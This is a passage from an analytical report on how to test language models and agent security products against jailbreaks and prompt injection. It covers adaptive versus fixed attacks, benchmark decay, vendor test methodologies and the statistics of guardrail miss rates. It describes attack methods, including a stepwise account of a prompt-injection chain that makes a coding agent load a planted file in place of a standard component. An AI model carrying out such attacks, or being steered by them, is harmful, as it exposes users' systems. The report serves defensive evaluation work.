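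The share of submissions that succeeded gives quite a different impression. Against GPT-5 Mini on a low reasoning setting with Spotlighting, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. Some defences look harmful on this measure. With Protect AI's filter, 32.5% of submissions to one Gemini model succeeded, compared with 12.8% without it. Shorter attacks earned more points, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The success rate therefore depends on who kept submitting as well as on the defence.

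CAISI, a US government center, worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to study another large public competition. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents their research.

#### Fixed, fresh and adaptive attacks on Claude models

Franco's study of Anthropic's models makes it possible to separate two things that adaptive attacks usually combine: new wording and feedback from the target. It used four kinds of attack:

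| Attack | What one attempt contains | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | One prompt | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion without feedback | One prompt, newly written for the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision | Up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | A branching set of prompts, up to three levels deep | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

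(The figures for repeated revision cover only part of the request set, and a different part for each model.)

Each tree search attempt contains many prompts, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with that of the fixed disguises. The gap is smaller when counted by request, but tree search still succeeds more often. On Opus 4.8, the fixed disguises broke at most 1.0% of requests, which assumes that all 80 successes came from different requests, while tree search broke 8.5%. On Fable 5, the figures are at most 0.2% for the fixed disguises and 5.0% for tree search.

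The persuasion attack used no feedback. An attacking model rewrote each request once, and this worked on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, almost as many as tree search. Like AV-Comparatives' hand-built targeted attacks, this is a fixed test with fresh attacks. Feedback made a large difference on Fable 5 but a small one on Fable 5.1, so it can't be the only reason adaptive attacks succeed more often than old lists. About half of the successful tree searches also succeeded at their first step, before the attacker had much feedback to learn from.

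Attacks developed against one defended model can also work against another, so an attacker may not need to practise on the exact system it means to attack. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a model trained to discover new attack strategies. Its attacks succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model and then 57% of the time against a second.

#### A comparison with an undefended model

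He and colleagues tested eight defences, including their own, RETA, on AgentDojo with fixed attacks and six adaptive methods. Averaged over the undefended model and seven existing defences, the success rate of the most successful attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B.

Comparing these figures requires care, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. The researchers chose the 40 from cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, which probably raised the adaptive rates.

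The averages over all attacks of each kind help to show how much the choice mattered. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

On the undefended model, adaptive attacks on the selected cases succeeded no more often on average than fixed attacks on the full set, so the selection and the extra tries together did not raise the success rate. Against PIGuard, the same methods on the same 40 cases raised the success rate tenfold, to about the level of an undefended model. This is good evidence that PIGuard had learned to recognise the fixed attacks and that rewording them got past it.

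#### Defences that held up better

RETA is a partial exception to the prediction. The highest success rate among the six adaptive methods on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or 3 out of 40 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and no human attackers took part.

A low attack success rate in one team's adaptive test does not guarantee a low rate in another's. Adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time on average in He and colleagues' tests, and 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different models and cases, and the first figure averages several attacks while the second comes from a single strong one.

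*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a smaller drop for a defence that rewrites outside text as plain statements, removing any commands, and labels each piece by how far the model should trust its source. With an open Gemma model, the defence stopped 94% of fixed injections and 87% under adaptive attack. The same model without the defence stopped 27% of the fixed injections.

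The 87% comes from 30 scenarios, and its 95% interval runs from 70% to 95%, which is compatible with either no drop or a fivefold rise in successful attacks. The attacker was also limited to ten queries. In every pairing that Nasr and colleagues searched, at least half of the successful searches needed 13 or more queries, so a limit of ten would have missed many of their successes.

In Shkolnikov's design, a separate program decides which actions to allow, using only trusted inputs, so this part of the design does not depend on recognising attacks. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot authorise an action through this program, though it can still influence what the model writes. Nasr and colleagues did not include a related kind of defence among their 12, in which an agent plans its actions before reading any outside text. In most of the AgentDojo cases used, an injection could not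 have changed such a plan. The results for those 12 defences are therefore not evidence against designs that limit what an injected instruction can do.

Consistency training gave mixed results. For prompt injections, Shah and colleagues trained an attacker separately against each defended model and counted a case as broken if any of eight tries worked. After activity training, fixed attacks from one public set succeeded in only 0.7% of cases on Qwen3-8B and 2% on a Gemma model, but the trained attacker broke 59% and 96%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence was mediocre, but the fixed test did not exaggerate it. Fixed attacks succeeded in 39% of cases there and the trained attacker in 37%.

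Activity training did much better against jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded on nearly every request against the undefended models, but on almost none against three of the five defended models, even with 40 tries at each request. This is the best counter-evidence among these studies.

The jailbreak test has two weaknesses. Its attacker practised on about 1,800 attempts per model, compared with about 19,200 for the prompt-injection attacker. It also learned from examples made with PAIR, the repeated-revision method that supplied much of the defence's own training data, so it may have kept to the kinds of attack the defence was already trained against. A longer search from a different starting point would be a harder test.

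### Which attacks people use

There is very little evidence on the fourth prediction, that a probe set contains a smaller share of the attacks in use as it ages. Privacy restrictions keep researchers from working directly with providers' traffic, according to Piet and colleagues, who therefore built a substitute.

Researchers took 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. For each day from late February to late December 2023, they drew ten jailbreaks from the templates listed. Half the time, on average, they imitated a novice, who picks a template with probability proportional to its total votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who picks in proportion to how fast a template is gaining votes.

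In the resulting data, different templates dominate at different times, as predicted. But the data record votes rather than actual use, and the researchers chose the mix of novices and experienced users. With more novices, old favourites would have lasted longer. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate s, the share of attacks that are on the list, or how quickly s falls.

In the same study, researchers also examined about 1,200 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each of which had drawn a toxic response from a test model. They found 54 jailbreaks, too few to establish a trend over ten months.

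Some old attacks may also remain in use for a long time. In *RedDarwin*'s tests, three of the 14 published techniques still succeeded more than 40% of the time on average, and attackers have little reason to give up techniques that work. The evidence on prompt injections is even more limited, because the large search of web pages for planted instructions used only known phrases.

### Regressions and missing defences

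The fifth prediction was that old probes would still reveal a missing defence or a fault in a new version. For missing defences, the results depend on the model. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues' fixed injections succeeded 65% of the time without a defence and less than 3% of the time with either kind of consistency training. Anyone running that set would notice if the trained version had not been installed.

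A tester could not have used the same check to find out whether a filter was on with GPT-5 Mini, because AgentDojo's standard message never worked on that model, with or without any of the seven defences. This is the exception included in the prediction, where a model resists the old probes by itself.

Franco's results show a likely regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The two attacks tried on all three models, persuasion and tree search, had a combined success rate of 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%, but that of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

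Some of the difference comes from how often the models answered. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to 24%, and an empty response can never count as harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, the rates were closer for tree search but not for persuasion:

| Attack, answered attempts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
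| Persuasion without feedback | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came from its greater tendency not to answer. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's advantage against persuasion came either from real resistance or from facing a weaker attacker. A better attacker would not explain why child-safety requests became harder to break, but it could explain part of the rise in successful attacks in other categories. Franco treats the direction of the change as reliable and its size as uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

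Of the three models, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate whether a success needed one judge's vote or all five. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when a success needed at least three votes.

An inexpensive test without feedback exposed the regression, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check each new version. But the persuasion prompts were newly written for each model. Franco did not run the six fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether an old list of stored prompts would also have caught the regression.

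## Designing tests of language models that stay informative

Testers of language models can adapt the antivirus test designs that lasted, although a hosted model is harder to freeze than an antivirus product and gives answers that vary between runs. Different tests support different claims, so a tester has to decide what the score is for before choosing a test.

### Known sets for regression checks

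The easiest useful test is to run an old probe set on each new version of a model to catch regressions and missing guardrails. However, the score doesn't measure protection against attacks in general.

The tester should compare the versions probe by probe. Two versions that each let through 6 of 300 probes have identical scores, but if those are different probes, the update has opened six gaps and closed six others. Chance can produce the same pattern. If each probe works 1% of the time on an unchanged model, a run of all 300 will produce three successes on average, almost never with the same probes as the run before. The tester should therefore repeat any newly successful probe many times on both versions before calling it a regression.

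The set also needs some probes that still work on the model without a guardrail, or it can't show when the guardrail is missing. To check only whether a guardrail is present, vendors could agree on a harmless phrase that every guardrail blocks, as antivirus vendors did with the EICAR test file.

Running a known probe set takes little more than computing time. Gaming it is just as easy, since a vendor can store every probe in a filter. Vendors who advertise their scores have a reason to do this, but developers who use the set only for their own checks don't.

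### Frozen defences and later attacks

Anyone can freeze an open model or guardrail for a retrospective test by keeping a copy. For a hosted one, which only the provider can freeze, an outside tester needs either the provider's cooperation or a dated version that the provider has promised not to change.

The attacks need reliable dates too. A researcher may report a jailbreak to a developer months before publishing it, so the developer could have trained on it before the freeze. A jailbreak that seems new may also be an old one in different words. Testers can reduce both problems by asking developers when they first heard of each attack and by grouping attacks by technique, so that a December paraphrase of a March jailbreak doesn't count as new.

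Piet and colleagues released their dated prompts as a benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the experiment on their own detectors. But the prompts end in December 2023, and the training data of a detector built on a recent language model may include all of them. The benchmark therefore works as a retrospective test only for researchers who control their detector's training data.

The score estimates d_new, but only for attackers who weren't trying to beat this defence. It understates how well a defence works if that defence depends on frequent updates, as Cisco's does, just as tests of frozen antivirus products left out the protection provided by their vendors' servers. Testers can run the frozen and current versions on the same new attacks and report both scores. The difference shows how much the updates contribute.

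The main drawback is the wait, since six months of later attacks take six months to appear. A vendor that knows the freeze date can also schedule a large update for the day before, so the tester should not announce the date in advance.

Between tests, a provider may want a warning when its list of attacks is out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's internal representations of incoming attacks with those of attacks from known sources. It raises an alarm when the incoming attacks have changed enough to justify recalibrating the defence or adding a new source to the list. The detector doesn't need to know whether each attack worked, so nobody has to judge the responses. It presumably helps less when attacks haven't already been separated from ordinary traffic.

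### Private and renewed sets

A private set loses some of its value the first time a tester uses it on a hosted system, because the prompts go to the provider's servers. Tencent appears to have learned of a new antivirus speed test in this way. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the prompts, but the tester would have trouble checking that it complied. After the first use, it is safer to use the set for regression checks and write new probes for the next proper test.

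Keeping the probes secret also prevents readers from checking them. A tester could publish a hash of the set before the test, and the set itself after retiring it. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the probes in between, and judge their quality.

Some evidence suggests that guardrail models perform much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. The study suggests that training on public prompts may explain the drop, but the new prompts could also have been harder.

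Benchmarks in other fields also become less informative over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the leading systems scored too close together for small differences to mean much.

Researchers at Microsoft tried to make renewal cheap in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). Their method works as follows:

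1. Run existing attack programs on a small group of development models to produce a pool of candidate prompts.
2. Use a selection algorithm to pick an effective subset.
3. Test other models on that subset.
4. Rerun the process when the set becomes too easy or developers may have trained on it.

The researchers tested the resulting sets on 13 models not used to build them, including proprietary and newer ones. The sets produced failures considerably more effectively than existing safety benchmarks and still distinguished well between models. Every model also receives the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which a search program happens to find more effective prompts for one model than another.

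A renewed set is still a fixed test, though. Its success rate doesn't estimate how often real attacks work, because the algorithm selected the prompts for their effectiveness. If a tester reruns the same attack programs on the same development models, the new prompts may also have a lot in common with the old ones, like copies of a virus made by one polymorphic engine. A developer could also run the published method and train on its output. Testers would have to change the attack programs and the development models from time to time, which requires human work.

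### Agent tests scored by outcome

When a model acts as an agent, testers can check what it did, for example whether money moved or a file left the network. The anti-malware industry now has advice on such tests in AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). Contributors came from vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure, and from test laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. AMTSO released a draft in June, took comments until 20 July, and adopted the guidelines on 2 September. The details that follow come from the June draft and may differ in the adopted text.

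The draft covers products that claim to protect agents, wherever those products run, such as in the browser, in the operating system or between the agent and its tools. It doesn't cover how well a model resists jailbreaks on its own, so a test of a bare model with HarmBench is outside its scope, although the same checks would improve many such tests.

#### Attacks that work without the product

Before testing a product, the tester should run each attack with the product absent or switched off. If the attack does no harm, the tester shouldn't credit the product for stopping it or count letting it through as a miss. AgentDojo's standard message would have failed this check on GPT-5 Mini, which resisted it without any defence.

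An attack may stop working within days. The server meant to receive the stolen data may go offline, or the model's provider may release an update that makes the model ignore the injection. AMTSO calls such scenarios inactive and compares them to malware samples that no longer run. It recommends checking each scenario before and after the test where feasible. The tester can also imitate the attacker's server, so that the attack still works if the real server goes offline.

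#### Refusals by the model

The model may ignore an injection without any help from the security product. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, the model ignores 90 of them on its own, and the product blocks 5 of the other 10. The user is safe from 95% of the attacks, but the product stops only half of those the model would have carried out. The 95% figure would probably fall if a buyer used the product with a model that follows more injections.

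The draft therefore separates six outcomes:

| What happened | How the tester records it |
|---|---|
| The product stopped or seriously disrupted the harmful action | Prevented |
| The product raised an alert, but the harmful action went ahead | Detected but not prevented |
| The model refused without the product's help | Model refusal, with no credit to the product |
| The model remarked that something looked suspicious, but the harmful action went ahead | Model recognition, with no credit to the product |
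| The harmful action went ahead and the product did nothing | Missed |
| The tester couldn't tell | Inconclusive |

A product can earn credit at any stage of an attack. If it misses the injected instruction but blocks the tool call that would have sent the data, it has prevented the attack. An alert that arrives after the data has been sent counts only as detection.

#### Repeats, false positives and sources

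An agent may behave differently each time, so the draft recommends repeating runs where the variation matters and reporting the spread of outcomes and the margin of error. The tester chooses the number of runs. For independent scenarios, the tester should also reset the agent's conversation, memory and files between runs, because one attack may otherwise affect the result of the next.

Tests for false positives should use legitimate work that resembles an attack. For example, an analyst may have permission to export a large part of a database, and a developer may ask an agent to search code for passwords left in it by mistake. The draft keeps these results separate from the detection rate. It also distinguishes automatic blocking from asking the user for approval, and recommends describing whether the request gives a reasonable user enough information to decide. Similarly, Emsisoft's score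 in AV-Comparatives' testing depended heavily on how the laboratory counted decisions left to the user.

The report should state where the attacks came from. Vendors may contribute some, but no single vendor's should dominate the set. The working group also intends to consider whether it can safely publish standard attacks and reference environments. Publishing them would make results easier to compare, but it would also give every vendor the test in advance, as the members of the WildCore arrangement had it.

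Following all this advice takes a lot of computing and labour. Testing one product on 50 scenarios, with ten runs each and full checks before and after, takes 1,500 agent runs, and someone must also build a realistic simulated office or bank. The results may not apply to another model, or even to the same model in different software. A vendor could also tune its product to recognise the laboratory's simulated environment.

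### Commercial tests in 2026

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a test plan for guardrail products, dated three months before AMTSO's draft. It lists 18 products for possible inclusion, among them Google's Model Armor and F5's AI runtime security. There are 32 scenarios: 8 for inputs, 13 for outputs, 3 for documents that the model retrieves, and 8 for false positives. The plan excludes products made only for agents, so AMTSO's guidelines would apply to just part of it, but comparing the two is still useful:

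| | AMTSO's June draft | SecureIQLab's March plan |
|---|---|---|
| Run without the product | Before the test, and preferably after it too | None described |
| Refusals by the model | Separate count | No separate count |
| Repeated runs | Where variation matters, with the spread of outcomes | Several runs of each case, number not stated |
| False positives | Separate results | Eight scenarios |
| Settings | Stated in the report | Vendor's recommended defaults |

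Testing at default settings is a strength, because CrowdStrike's maximum settings complicated its antivirus result. The laboratory also combines predefined cases with manual attacks, and keeps each vendor's test environment separate so that no product learns from another's test. But the plan doesn't specify a budget for the manual attackers, so readers wouldn't know how hard they had tried.

Its scoring makes the security result harder to interpret because it combines blocking and logging. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without a useful log, and 25% for one that it logs but lets through. If every attack has equal weight, a product that blocks everything and logs nothing scores 75%. So does a product that blocks and logs three attacks in four but neither blocks nor logs the fourth. A buyer who mainly wants to stop attacks would much prefer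 the first product, but needs separate counts of blocked and logged attacks to identify it.

SecureIQLab describes the test as self-funded and sells vendors the right to use the results in marketing. It accepts opt-out requests only if the product is out of scope or not generally available, or if publishing would not serve the public interest, so a vendor can't withdraw just because it dislikes its score. AMTSO's test calendar entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date, but SecureIQLab does not appear to have published the comparative results.

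Results from two other SecureIQLab tests are public because the vendor announced them. F5 (2026) reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be less than 0.2 percentage points. But the announcement does not include a false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how much legitimate use the product would have blocked at the same settings.

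The precision is also less helpful than it looks. The same laboratory found that the product blocked 99.33% of prompt injections in this test and 95% in the other, where it ran alongside F5's web application firewall. The choice of attacks affected the results far more than the margin of error did. The difference may come from the kinds of injection, since F5 describes the higher figure in terms of direct attacks, while the category in the other test normally includes indirect ones.

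In the second test, F5's firewall alone scored 19% against attacks on language models, and adding AI Guardrails raised the score to 97%. This comparison shows the guardrail's contribution better than the 97% by itself would. A run with neither product would still be needed to show how much of the 19% came from attacks that would have failed anyway.

NSS Labs (2026) announced another methodology in April, with eight areas of testing and hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which reduces the problem that WildCore created. Many of the variations may come from the same few techniques, so their number is less reassuring. NSS Labs also tests evasion techniques and performance under stress. It plans to avoid naming one winner and to test each product on the features its vendor documents, so readers will need to check that two products faced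 the same attacks before comparing them. NSS Labs does not appear to have published results yet.

F5, which sells guardrails, engaged SecureIQLab for the 19,679-attack test but says it had no part in designing or running it. According to its *Setting the standard* (2026), F5 also worked with AWS, Microsoft and NSS Labs on two white papers that tell buyers how to evaluate AI security products. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports their argument that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. F5 benefits if buyers accept this argument.

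A vendor that pays for a test can often choose whether to publicise it, so buyers are more likely to see the good scores. This selection is a larger concern than altered results, and none of these arrangements is evidence that anyone altered a result.

### Adaptive tests with a stated budget

AMTSO earlier suggested rating an antivirus product by how much effort it takes to defeat. This approach suits language models well because a program that searches for attacks can count its queries. A tester can report the share of cases that attackers broke after 1, 10, 100 and 800 queries, which is far more informative than the final figure alone. For human attackers, the tester can report how many there were, how experienced they were and how many hours they spent. The tester also has to report what the attackers could see, such as a guardrail's confidence scores.

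If nobody breaks the defence, the test supports the claim that these attackers found no working attack with that much effort. It puts no statistical limit on what other attackers could do, since the attempts aren't a random sample of attacks. A single successful attack is more conclusive because it proves that the defence has a gap.

Attack programs are cheaper than human attackers and other researchers can rerun them, but people try things that nobody put in the program. A serious test should use both if the tester can afford it. The developer can make the result look better by hiring weak attackers, allowing few queries, or suspending the attackers' accounts partway through the test. The test report should give the effect of any suspensions separately from the model's own resistance.

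Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. It became the default in mid-August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode's resistance to prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

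Rehberger's attack began with an ordinary request to summarise a web page:

1. The page's server refused the agent's normal method of fetching it, so the agent tried a command-line tool instead.
2. The server then sent the tool to a ZIP file, which the agent unpacked.
3. The agent declined to run an unknown program from the archive and wrote its own small script.
4. It ran the script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had put a file with the same name as a standard component.
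5. The script loaded Rehberger's file in place of the real one.

The page contained no instruction to do anything harmful, so a filter for malicious instructions would have had little to detect. A test scored by outcome would still record that the attacker's code had run.

Both results can be correct. If all 720 runs in the commissioned test had been independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, there were effectively 72 trials and the bound is about 4%. Neither bound covers an attack that someone designs after studying this agent. The commissioned test was informative about its own scenarios, but a buyer would have been wrong to take 0.00% as the chance of a successful attack.

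### A guardrail with no failures

Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail on 300 probes and it stops every one. If the probes are independent random draws from the attacks of interest, the 95% upper confidence bound on the guardrail's miss rate is about 1%.

Now suppose that the 300 probes are 30 variants of each of 10 templates, and that the guardrail always stops either all the variants of a template or none. The vendor has really run ten trials, so the bound becomes

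1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The guardrail could miss a quarter of such templates and still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Real variants usually fall between these extremes. Kaur's correction for related probes gives these approximate bounds for families of 30:

| Correlation within a family (ρ) | Effective number of probes | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
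| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A vendor can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. It would need results from a weaker guardrail or an earlier version, and ρ might differ for those systems. Using more templates is safer. With 100 templates and three variants of each, the bound is 3% even if all variants of a template always give the same result, and the vendor still runs only 300 probes. Most of the extra effort goes into writing 90 more templates that really differ.

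The next step is to work out what a low miss rate means for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A guardrail that stops 99.5% of attempts would probably fail at least once in 200 attempts. At a 1% miss rate, which is compatible with a perfect score on 300 independent probes, the chance of at least one failure rises to 87%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a miss rate under 0.026%. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 11,700 independent probes without a failure.

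An average of 0.5% can also describe quite different guardrails. Imagine 1,000 possible attacks. Against guardrail A, each of them works 0.5% of the time. Against guardrail B, five always work and the other 995 never do. The attacker's chances depend on the strategy:

| What the attacker does | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one attack, chosen at random, 200 times | 63% | 0.5% |
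| Sends 200 different attacks once each | 63% | 67% |
| Reuses an attack that has worked once | 0.5% per attempt | 100% |

Guardrail B is much worse once an attacker finds one of its gaps, especially if the attacker shares the prompt. A test that sends each probe once can't distinguish the two guardrails. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes sending each attack several times, in a new conversation each time, and calculating its success rate. These rates would clearly identify the five prompts that work on guardrail B. Repeats multiply the cost, so a tester with a small budget could try every attack once and repeat only those that got through. This would miss most of the rare successes on guardrail A but identify the reliable attacks.

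The same reasoning applies to F5's much larger test, in which its guardrail missed 323 of 19,679 attacks. A random sample of 200 attacks from the full set would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that the guardrail missed.

### What a test report should state

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. Some compare rates that measure different things. For example, Nasr and colleagues compared one try with the best of up to 800. Other comparisons rely on poor measurements.

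Articles on benchmarks often omit statistical uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 such articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

AMTSO's draft already asks for the product's version and settings, the sources of the attacks, the definition of each outcome and the known limits of the environment. It also recommends keeping prompts and logs long enough for others to check a disputed result. For the guardrail with 300 probes, a reader would need at least the following:

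| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the vendor last updated the guardrail, when each attack first appeared, and when the test ran |
| Sources | Who wrote the templates, how the tester chose them, and how many came from vendors |
| Exposure | Whether the vendor had seen the probes or similar ones, and whether its servers received them during the test |
| Attacker's access | What the attackers knew about the guardrail and what it showed them after each attempt |
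| Attacker's budget | The number of queries per case, and for human attackers the number of people and hours |
| Judge | What counted as a success, who or what decided, and how often that judge makes each kind of error |
| False positives | How many harmless prompts the guardrail blocked at the same settings, out of how many, and what kind they were |
| Uncertainty | The unit of an attempt, the number of templates as well as probes, the number of repeats, and the resulting interval |

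If the model behind the guardrail can refuse attacks by itself, the report should also include the success rate with the guardrail off. A vendor that won't disclose the probes can still provide everything in the table. If the table listed 10 under "templates" and "0 of 300" under "successes", a reader could work out the 26% bound without seeing any prompts.
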